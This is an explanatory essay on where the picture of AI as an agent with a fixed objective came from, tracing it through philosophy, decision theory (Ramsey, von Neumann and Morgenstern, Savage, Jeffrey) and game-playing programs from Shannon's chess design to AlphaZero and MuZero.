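# Where the picture of AI as an agent with a fixed objective came from

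## What is the fixed-objective picture of an agent?

The fixed-objective picture divides an advanced AI system into an objective that never changes and a model of the world that the system uses to pursue it. "Agent" here means anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it acts on somebody's behalf. A good deal of writing on the dangers of AI assumes this picture, including the well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. The ideas behind it are older than that writing and come from philosophy, economics and several generations of AI programs.

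A small delivery robot in an office building has a map of the corridors and an address, room 214. If someone changes the address to room 309, the map stays the same and the robot goes to a different room. If instead the address stays room 214 but the map changes because builders have blocked the east corridor, the robot takes the west corridor to the same door.

The address is the robot's objective. A system's objective is whatever its makers built or trained it to bring about. The map is the robot's world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions. A map of corridors is a very simple world model, but it is enough to work out where the robot will be if it turns left. Before it moves, the robot searches by trying out sequences of turns on the map until it finds one that ends at the address. In *Problem Solving as Search*, a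 section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), David Poole and Alan Mackworth stress that this kind of search happens entirely inside the agent, unlike a robot's search for keys under cushions. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, however the system computes it. The robot would have a policy whether it searched the map at every junction or followed a printed sheet of directions.

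Poole and Mackworth make this division exact in *State Spaces*. They define a search problem as a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the new state after an action, a goal test that is true or false of any state, and a criterion for what counts as an acceptable solution. The first four correspond to the robot's map and its starting position. The last two are its objective, which therefore includes more than the address. Two robots with the same map and address may take different routes if one has to find the shortest path and the other the path that uses the least energy.

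Either part can be wrong while the other is right. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. The same drone could deliver a bomb if it had a different goal. If its goal is right but its map labels a highway as the destination, it will leave the pizza in traffic.

### Five features

The robot is a mild example, and the fixed-objective picture involves more than a map and an address. It has five features, and an agent can lack any of them.

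- The objective is separate from the world model, so that one could replace either and leave the other alone. The printed sheet of directions is a counterexample: it gets the robot to room 214, but it contains no address that anyone could swap, and to send the robot to room 309 somebody has to write a new sheet.
- The objective is single: one standard settles every choice. Poole and Mackworth describe a more ambitious delivery robot in *Prototypical Applications*, one that takes orders in ordinary language and has to choose sensibly when its goals conflict. (A rule that weighs the goals against each other would make the objective single again, so designers can restore this feature fairly cheaply.)
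- The objective is unchanging, in the sense that nothing the system learns or works out ever alters it. People are the obvious counterexample, since they take up aims, revise them and drop them.
- The objective is in command of everything the system does. Suppose the robot has a bumper switch that cuts the motors whenever it touches something. The switch works the same way whatever the address is, and whether or not stopping helps the delivery.
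- The objective is open-ended: it concerns the whole world, and there is no point at which it is finished. The delivery robot fails this one completely, because once the parcel is in room 214 there is nothing left to do.

In this picture, an objective is fixed if the agent's own planning never changes it. A dispatcher can still change the robot's objective by typing in a new address, so a fixed objective may last only ten minutes.

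Open-endedness depends on the world model as well as the goal. In Poole and Mackworth's parcel-delivery search problem, the state includes where the robot and parcels are, but not whether the parcels are fragile, how full the battery is or what colour the floor is. A goal test can only check what is in the state, so a goal defined over this state cannot be about the whole world, however long the robot runs.

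Some systems have only a goal or only a world model. A thermostat has a set point, say 20 degrees, but no world model. Levine shows this by wiring its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat keeps the air conditioner on, and the room gets colder still. "Scientist AI", a proposal by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, would have a world model but no goal. As *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it, the system would form theories about the world from evidence but would not act on the world. It could still serve as a check on another AI by answering questions about what that AI's proposed action would do.

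A system that kept succeeding however one rewired its surroundings would differ from the thermostat, and Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes the difference precise. The theorem concerns an agent whose utility function (a number for each outcome, higher for the outcomes it prefers) is known, and whose decisions do not alter the variables it is scored on. Somebody changes one local mechanism in its environment after another, and tells the agent each time. If the agent's choices stay close to the best possible under every such change, those choices alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its score. The closer the choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the reconstruction.

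This is decent evidence that very adaptable agents have a world model in some sense, but it is not evidence for separateness. As Levine points out, the theorem leaves open how the model is represented inside the agent, or whether it is represented there at all. If the utility function is also unknown, many pairings of a goal and a model fit the same behaviour. If the delivery robot stops outside room 216, you can't tell from that trip whether its address is 216, or its address is 214 and its map has the two doors swapped.

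### The wrapper structure

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who doubts the picture, gave its clearest modern statement in a 2022 question on the forum LessWrong, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). There, nostalgebraist sets out a set of assumptions that kept coming up in writing on AI alignment, and calls the result the "wrapper structure". A follow-up essay, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, appeared the same year.

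A system with this structure has one fixed final goal, which its internal workings will never modify without outside interference. Its outermost process, the wrapper, optimises for that goal, or at least the system behaves as though it does. The wrapper chooses which of the system's abilities to use at any moment and how to use them, and they have no control over the wrapper. The abilities may well have narrower goals. A chess routine, for example, aims at winning at chess. This routine, rather than the wrapper, explains why the system plays well, since a final goal about paperclips contains no information about how to play chess.

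By definition, a wrapper structure has a single, unchanging final goal that controls the agent's behavior. This goal is separate from all the agent's abilities, including its ability to model the world. The goal need not be open-ended. A wrapper whose final goal concerned only one parcel in one room would still be a wrapper, though presumably a fairly harmless one. People disagree about whether training would ever produce such a structure, which is what nostalgebraist was asking.

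### Older roots

The distinction between ends and means goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor takes healing as given and asks what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, until he reaches something he can do now. He gives up if a necessary step is impossible. This is a search backwards from the goal, and a course page at Calvin University cites the same chapter as the source of the method in the General Problem Solver, an AI program of 1957. Many scholars think that Aristotle's phrase for "means" also covers working out what the end consists of. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack 2013) instead takes the denial at face value, but adds that for Aristotle our ends come from nature and remain open to other kinds of reasoning. On either reading, an Aristotelian end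 is much more open to reasoning than a wrapper's goal.

David Hume separated reason from desire more sharply. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called reason the "slave of the passions": it finds out what causes what, but the impulse to act comes from elsewhere. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, my desire stops because it depended on that belief. Interpreters still argue over details, including whether Hume believed in practical reason at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* records. Hume did not think a single passion was in charge. He thought people have many passions, calm and violent, which push against each other with varying results, and that people often knowingly act against their own interest. His account therefore anticipates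 the separation of reason from desire in the fixed-objective picture, but is a poor forerunner of the rest.

An early version of the world model appears in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the Cambridge psychologist Craik proposed that thinking works by imitating the process one wants to predict. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations as tides do, so its output rose and fell with the sea. Craik suggested that an organism might similarly carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and its own possible actions, which would let it try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. He says little in the chapter about what makes an alternative best, beyond the survival value of being able to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is among the works on AI that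 still trace the idea to him, and it also reports that researchers disagree about whether language models contain world models. They disagree partly because "world model" has many meanings, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) shows.

### The picture in a current textbook form

The division is still where a newcomer starts. Levine's section on agents begins with a world model written as a pair (p, T). Here p gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. The agent follows a policy π, and once π is fixed the world model assigns a probability to every complete history τ of states, observations and actions. Only then does Levine add a utility function u(τ), a number for each such history. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected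 utility, that is, the highest average of u(τ) when each history is weighted by the probability that (p, T) gives it under π:

π* = the policy π that maximises E[u(τ)]

The delivery robot fits this picture. u and T can be replaced independently, so a new u doesn't change the predictions for any given policy. The picture is one version of what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model" of AI.

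Levine gives a second account of agency, from theoretical neuroscience, in which the goal is a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. A creature that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. Its beliefs are also a probability distribution, but the two distributions must be separate and able to differ. If the creature's predictions replaced its goal distribution, it would avoid surprise by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there.

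Neither account, though, requires u to be about the whole world, or to stay the same for longer than the problem lasts, so those features have to come from somewhere else. To find their source, we can check which of the five features each design had, from decision theory through the chess and planning programs to AIXI, an idealised optimal agent.

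## Why does decision theory separate beliefs from desires?

Levine's formula, in which an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Decision theory describes an agent using probabilities, which measure how strongly it believes things, and utilities, which measure how much it wants each outcome. It needs both because a single choice, like the delivery robot's stop outside room 216, doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs or its desires are responsible.

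In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He could offer the person bets on it, but whether people take a bet also depends on how much they want the prize. His solution starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin will land heads. Suppose Anna prefers cake to bread, and she can choose between two bets. The first gives her cake on heads and bread on tails, and the second gives her bread on heads and cake on tails. If she has no preference between them, she believes in heads to degree one half, and we know this without knowing how much she likes cake.

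The coin can then be used to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a bet that pays A on heads and D on tails, and one that pays B on heads and C on tails, then the gap in value between A and B must equal the gap between C and D. Enough comparisons like this produce a scale of value, which can be used to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between a prize three quarters of the way up the scale and a bet that pays the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, she believes to degree 3/4 that it will rain.

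### Four axioms and a scale

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made the problem easier in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by assuming that the agent already knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does. That leaves only the desires to measure. Their agent chooses among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Modern accounts often boil their conditions down to four axioms:

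- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

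A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone could keep taking money from an agent with circular preferences by charging it for each swap. The other axioms are easier to doubt. *Preferences and Utility*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, goes through a famous case against independence, which the economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of $2.5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in a shared 89% chance, which pays $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. Under independence, what the shared part pays shouldn't matter, so nobody who obeys the axiom can have both preferences.

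Whether completeness is doubtful depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of two more people learning to read versus two more people living to sixty. It isn't obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank these. But if a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because anyone who faces the two options will end up doing something.

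Suppose an agent does satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that there is then a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a lottery that gives outcome o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂, and so on:

u(lottery) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If you multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, every choice stays the same. It therefore makes no sense to call an outcome with utility 10 twice as good as one with utility 5, or to compare one person's utilities with another's.

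The proof is constructive, in that it contains a recipe for finding the numbers. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of anything in between is the chance of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure thing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If you would just as soon have Bangkok as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. (On a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it would have a utility of 4.)

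Once every outcome has such a number, the averaging formula follows easily. Suppose a coin toss gives you either Bangkok or Cardiff. Since you are indifferent between Bangkok and its matching lottery, you can swap one for the other. You then get Cardiff directly half the time, and through the lottery in 3/4 of the other half. Your total chance of Cardiff is 7/8, which is also the coin toss's expected utility. On this scale, an option's expected utility is the chance of the best prize that would make a lottery as good as that option. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore chooses the option for which this chance is highest.

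### "As if"

In this theory, utilities come from preferences, so Cardiff has a higher utility because you prefer it, not the other way round. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as whatever one can legitimately average in this way.

The theorem shows that consistent choices can be described as maximising expected utility, but this doesn't mean that anything inside the agent calculates expected utilities. The computer scientist Jon Doyle made this point to AI researchers in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992). He noted that the theory only requires an agent's choices to be the best by its own preferences, however it arrives at them. Even a fixed rule that always gives the same answer is rational whenever that answer happens to be best. A traveller can choose rationally by copying a like-minded companion who knows the country better, and a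 soldier who dives to the ground at the whistle of a shell does well not to stop and calculate. Doyle thought AI designers should normally prefer these implicit methods because they need less computation.

The delivery robot with a printed sheet of directions is a similar case. If its trips satisfy the axioms, a utility function describes them, but the sheet doesn't contain one.

Ramsey seems to have moved towards this reading. In 1929 he wrote a postscript to his essay, *Probability and Partial Belief*, in which he stopped treating the probabilities as psychology and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Many philosophers want a stronger reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* give the main argument for one, which is that if someone's preferences fit the expected utility formula, the best explanation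 may be that real beliefs and desires produced them. I think this is a decent argument about people, who can also tell you what they believe and want, but a much worse one about the robot, whose sheet of directions already explains every turn.

### Savage, and probabilities that come from choices

Outside casinos, agents rarely know the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both probabilities and utilities from choices. He described an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leaves you dry but encumbered if it rains, and encumbered for nothing if it doesn't. If you prefer a bet that pays $100 when it rains to one that pays $100 when it doesn't, then, according to Savage, you think rain is more likely than not. By comparing bets on rain with bets on more and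 more finely divided events, he could turn such rankings into exact probabilities. An agent whose choices satisfy his axioms has a single probability for each event and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Inferring your belief from your bet assumes that $100 is worth the same to you in rain as in dry weather. Without that assumption, your bets can be explained by more than one combination of probabilities and utilities. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, and the utilities are those in the upper half of this table. In the lower half, the probabilities are 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather, and I have multiplied all the utilities in rain by 2.5 and those in dry weather by 0.625.

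| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take umbrella | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Probability** | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Take umbrella | 20 | 3.75 | 7 |
| Leave it | 0 | 6.25 | 5 |

Both descriptions give the same expected utilities, and would for any other option, because only the product of probability and utility affects the result (0.2 × 2.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 are both 0.5). One describes a person who thinks rain is as likely as not, and the other a person who thinks rain is fairly unlikely but for whom whatever happens on a wet day matters four times as much as on a dry one. You could not tell from any choice between acts which person you were dealing with.

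Savage's assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state rules out the second description. If $100 has a utility of 10 in both kinds of weather on the first description, it has 25 in the rain and 6.25 in the dry on the second. But the person's choices don't show that the assumption is true. Savage's axioms do guarantee that if you prefer $100 to $50 in the rain, you also prefer it in the dry, and both descriptions satisfy that condition. They differ in *how much* better $100 is than $50 in each kind of weather, which the axioms don't constrain.

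Money may be much less use to you when you are seriously ill, so a bet on your own good health may be a poor measure of how healthy you expect to be. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane extended the problem in 1990 with an example about two currencies. In a simplified version, suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen next week, and a trader's choices fit a probability of 1/2 for each, assuming a dollar is equally valuable either way. A yen is then worth twice as many dollars in the first case as in the second. Someone who assumed instead that a yen is equally valuable either way would infer probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 from the same choices. Both descriptions satisfy Savage's assumption and differ only in which currency they treat as equally valuable in both cases.

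One way to separate beliefs from desires is to ask people about hypothetical cases, such as what they would choose if they knew that the chance of rain was 30%. But this method relies on what people say they would do in situations they aren't in.

Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* bears on whether there is a fact about which description is right. It explains when two descriptions are merely different ways of saying the same thing. For example, measuring belief on a scale from 1 to 10, and adjusting the averaging rule to match, presumably changes nothing of substance. But Elliott argues that descriptions can agree on every preference and still attribute different psychologies.

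### An agent inside the world

Savage's theory also treats the agent as oddly separate from its world. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, object that the agent has beliefs about states but none about its own acts. It also has to rank every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, even acts it knows to be impossible, such as settling by coin toss whether there is a nuclear attack.

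They favour the theory in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem. The theory treats everything as a proposition, including acts such as "I take the umbrella", and the agent has a probability and a desirability for each one. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true.

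The drawback is that coherent preferences no longer fix a single set of probabilities, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) acknowledge in *Notes to Decision Theory*. Suppose you think a good day (desirability 1) and a bad day (desirability −1) are equally likely. Someone else is more optimistic about the chance of a good day, which they put at 3/4, but thinks a bad day would be worse. They give a good day a desirability of 2/3 and a bad day a desirability of −2. The average is 0 for both of you. The other person's numbers come from multiplying each of your probabilities by 1 + d/2, where d is the desirability, and dividing d by the same factor. If you apply that rule to every proposition, the two of you will rank all of them identically.

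The rule fails if things can get bad without limit, because some probabilities would be negative. One way to restore uniqueness, mentioned in the discussion below *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, is therefore to assume that desirabilities have no bounds. The other is to let the agent compare likelihoods directly, in addition to having preferences, so that its beliefs no longer have to be inferred from its choices.

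### Planners and rewards

So far the agent has always chosen well by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They considered an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, the system has to infer both a person's reward function (a number for each action in each state) and their "planner", which turns that reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases.

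In their setup, the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so it can predict exactly what the person would do in any situation. Even so, any reward is compatible with the policy, because a planner could ignore the reward it is given and always return that policy.

By their argument, at least three odd explanations perfectly fit the delivery robot's behavior on its way to room 214. The robot might want nothing and carry out a fixed policy. It might get a reward of 1 for each turn it takes and 0 for any other, and always choose the turn with the highest immediate reward. Or it might hate every turn it takes and always choose what it likes least.

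Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to rule out silly ones, doesn't rule these out. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The silly pairs consist of the policy plus a few short operations, so they are very close to the minimum length. They argue that the pair we would consider reasonable, with the person's real aims and real biases, is more complex. Simplicity also doesn't separate a reasonable pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans against those wants, because flipping two signs takes almost no code.

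The argument isn't fully formal, since the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is very short. They think it holds for any sensible language, and I find that plausible. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, there will be some reward it can't rule out under which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst possible one. They propose giving the AI what they call normative assumptions, which it can't learn from observation. People must share some of these already, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

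Their theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, not evidence found by opening up the delivery robot, such as "214" stored in a register.

### How many of the five features does this supply?

Decision theory supplies a single objective. Completeness and transitivity put every option in one ranking, and the utility function then determines every trade-off. Doyle contrasts this with the goals in AI programs of the time, which specified what was desirable but not which of two desirable things mattered more.

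The theory also formally separates the objective from the world model. Savage's agent has one function for beliefs and another for desires, and you can replace either without changing the other. But other pairs of functions can fit the same choices, so the theorems give no reason to expect two separate parts inside the agent.

The objective controls everything the agent does almost by definition, because the utility function is a summary of whatever is in control, which may be a switch. If a robot has a bumper switch that cuts its motors, and its behaviour satisfies the axioms with the switch included, then some utility function describes all of that behaviour, including the emergency stops.

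The theorems don't require an agent's objective to stay fixed. Doyle points out that preferences may change over time, and deliberately discusses only the preferences an agent has at one instant. Standard treatments include a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence but no corresponding rule for desires. Readers can easily mistake that gap for a claim that a rational agent's desires never change.

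Having a utility function doesn't make an agent's goals open-ended either, since the function might rank only three holidays. Poole and Mackworth stress that rationality puts no conditions on the shape of a utility function. They give the example of Chris, who wants a $30 toy and a $20 toy and doesn't want more than $60, since any more would only be a worry. Savage advised making decisions in "small worlds" that leave out most of what could happen, because nobody can have a utility for everything. Naudé's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) argues that this restricts AI systems built on the theory to narrow applications, where worries about alignment are less urgent. That argument was easier to make when AI systems were narrow.

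An economist watching a shopper has to infer preferences from choices, and runs into every problem above. But someone who builds a machine can write a probability function into one part of it and a utility function into another, so that the two really are separate. As Doyle observed, an artificial agent's preferences may be a matter of design rather than interpretation. They still needn't match the designer's own. The designer may make a mistake, or may intend the difference, as when one person builds two competing agents. The machine may also change its preferences as it gains experience.

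## What counts as the goal of a chess program?

If a machine's beliefs and desires can be built as separate parts, chess looks like the easiest place to do it, because everybody agrees on the moves and on what counts as winning. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave this agreement as one reason for starting with chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) set out the design that most early chess programs followed. But in that design, it is hard to separate the goal from knowledge of chess.

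### The rules as a world model

Shannon writes a position as 64 numbers, one for each square. A white pawn is 1, a white king is 6, the black versions are −1 and −6, and an empty square is 0. Another number gives the side to move. A full description also needs some facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a king has already moved, since that affects castling. A program called T₀ takes a position and a move and works out the position that follows. Six more programs each list the moves for one type of piece, and T₇ combines these lists and removes the illegal moves.

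Together these programs are an exact world model, since chess has no dice or hidden cards, but they don't contain an objective. A machine with only T₀ to T₇ could play legal chess by choosing moves at random. Shannon played a few games against that strategy and usually won by checkmate in four or five moves.

The rules don't determine what the opponent will do, so the program also needs a way to predict that. Shannon assumes that the opponent always makes the move that is worst for the program.

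In principle, a machine could then play perfectly. It would follow every line of play to the end of the game, score each ending as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and work backwards to find the best move now. The whole goal would be in the line of code that scores finished games. If someone swapped the +1 and the −1, the machine would play to be checkmated, and T₀ to T₇ would stay the same, just as the delivery robot's map stays the same when its address changes. (The predicted opponent would change, though. The machine would now expect its opponent to try not to win.)

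Shannon shows that calculating every line of play to the end of the game is infeasible. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. He says that at one line of play per microsecond, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. He also considers a dictionary that lists the right move for each of the roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. It would be the chess version of the printed sheet of directions, giving perfect play without containing a goal or predicting anything.

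### Scoring unfinished games

Shannon's solution is to stop the search after a few moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. The formula that does this is an evaluation function. His example, for a position P seen from White's side, amounts to:

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + further terms

Each small letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters d, s and i cover doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weak, and m covers the legal moves each side has. If White is a rook ahead but has two more doubled pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black, then f is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, the same score as for an extra knight.

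The 200 represents checkmate. The rules of chess never let anyone capture a king, but Shannon values the king above everything else combined, so losing it is worse than any other loss. He calls this artificial, and says that the 0.5 and 0.1 are his own rough guesses.

The program combines these estimates by a method called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. If White plays the first move, Black's best reply leaves a score of +1. After the second move, Black's best reply leaves −7, and after the third it leaves −6. White therefore plays the first move. Some of the positions after the other two moves might have scores well above +1, but Black wouldn't allow them. In symbols, White chooses the move that achieves

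max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of f)

and a deeper search adds more layers of max and min.

The evaluation function only works in quiet positions. If a program stops searching halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is briefly a queen ahead, its score will be very misleading. Shannon therefore adds one rule that detects unstable positions, so that the search continues past them, and another that decides which moves are worth exploring, giving high priority to checks and captures. Later programs kept this basic structure. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes a program as treating each position at its search limit as though the game had ended there, and scoring it mainly by material, with smaller adjustments for things like king safety.

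### Where did the goal go?

In a full search, the goal is one line of the program. In Shannon's formula, the king's 200 is close to being a goal, but queens matter because they help a player win, so the queen's 9 combines how much a win matters with how much a queen improves the chances of one. The umbrella example had the same difficulty, since only the product of probability and utility affected the choice. We might have hoped to separate those two by looking inside the agent, but looking inside the chess program doesn't help, because the programmer typed in the combined number.

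Shannon remarks that changing the coefficients easily changes the program's style of play. If someone lowers the queen's value from 9 to 7, nothing in the program determines whether this changes its goal or its estimate of how useful queens are.

A new goal shows the difference between the two kinds of number. Suppose we want the program to force an unwilling opponent to checkmate it, which chess problemists call a selfmate. Reversing the sign of f would be right for the king's 200 but wrong for the queen's 9. The reversed program would give its pieces away as fast as it could, but it would need its queen to force a selfmate, because a lone king can't do it. So someone would have to write a new evaluation function, even though the rules hadn't changed and the new goal takes one line to state.

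One could reply that f is only an estimate of how a full search would turn out, so all of f is knowledge and the goal is still to win. A designer would think of it this way, and the reading is reasonable when checkmate is within the search limit, where Shannon's machine will sacrifice a queen to get it. Beyond that limit, though, the machine plays for material and mobility as if they were the point of the game, and a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of winning. The reply eventually became much more convincing with programs that learned their evaluations.

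### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wanted a program to find the coefficients itself. The program he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) searched ahead as Shannon's did and scored positions with a weighted sum of terms. It used 16 terms at a time and had 22 more in reserve.

After each move, the program compared the score it had given the position at its previous turn with the score it now reached by looking ahead. The later score used more information, so if the two differed, the program adjusted the weights to bring the earlier kind of estimate closer to the later kind. It also replaced terms that seemed not to matter. During its first 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two came back to the top with their signs reversed.

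In a note, Samuel points out a loophole in this method. The program learned by making its scores agree with its later scores, and a scoring term can do this perfectly even if it has nothing to do with good play. For example, a program that scored positions by counting the squares on the board would get the same score every time and never find an error to correct.

He closed the loophole with a term that the program couldn't alter, the difference in the number of pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary men. He fixed the term's sign himself and described it as in effect one of the instructions "defining its task". If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning would have made it better at giving pieces away. This is the closest thing so far to a separate objective in a program that can't search to the end of the game, because changing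 one sign redirects everything the program learns afterwards.

But the fixed term, too, differs from the real goal of checkers, which is to leave the opponent with no legal move. The program tested for that separately. Having more pieces usually leads to a win, and Samuel trusted that connection enough to build it into the program.

He also had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play leads to a winning position, so a program that checks only whether it is winning has no basis for choosing the moves that finish the game. He reduced each score slightly for every step between the current position and the one being scored, so that a nearer win counted for more.

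After the first 28 games, players described the program as better than average. Samuel later judged his methods fairly harshly. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he called the improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had merit. Even players below master level had found ways to lead a later version into positions it handled badly.

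### Learning the evaluation, then the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned its evaluation entirely through self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a number v that predicts how the game will end. The program simulates hundreds of continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good values so far, or haven't been tried often. It averages the network's values instead of taking the minimax.

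For training, AlphaZero played against itself and scored each finished game z as −1, 0 or +1. Each training step adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when p matches π, the proportions in which the search tried the moves, so the network learns to suggest the moves the search favored without running the slow search itself. The third keeps the parameters small.

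AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games over nine hours, then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Shannon's +1, 0 and −1 are used here as a training signal, whereas he had placed them at the end of a search that was impossible to complete. The designers supplied the rules, which determine the legal moves, when a game ends and how it is scored. It is now fair to call v an estimate of the outcome, z, so the goal is in z and the network contains knowledge.

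However, this knowledge is specific to winning. The network predicts the results of games in which both sides play to win, and p lists moves that are good for winning. If someone swapped the scores for winning and losing, both sides would be trying to lose, and the network's predictions would no longer apply. Changing the goal still takes one line of code, but retraining the network would take nine more hours on more than 5,000 specialised chips.

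MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, also learned the world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero's search relied on the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three uses of the rules with a network. One part turns the board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts a good move and the eventual result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

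MuZero's training only requires the network to predict rewards, results and good moves. The hidden state need not match the real position or contain enough information to reconstruct it, so the world model may leave out anything that makes no difference to the score. In an Atari game, for example, it need not track scenery that never affects the points, so someone who wanted an agent with goals involving the scenery might have to replace the world model as well as the reward. Shannon's design mixed the objective with the evaluation but kept the rules separate, whereas MuZero's objective also affects which facts its model needs to represent.

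### Chess without search

Some chess programs now choose moves without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, about 15 billion estimates in all. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, their program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. Memorising the estimates wouldn't be enough to play well, since almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

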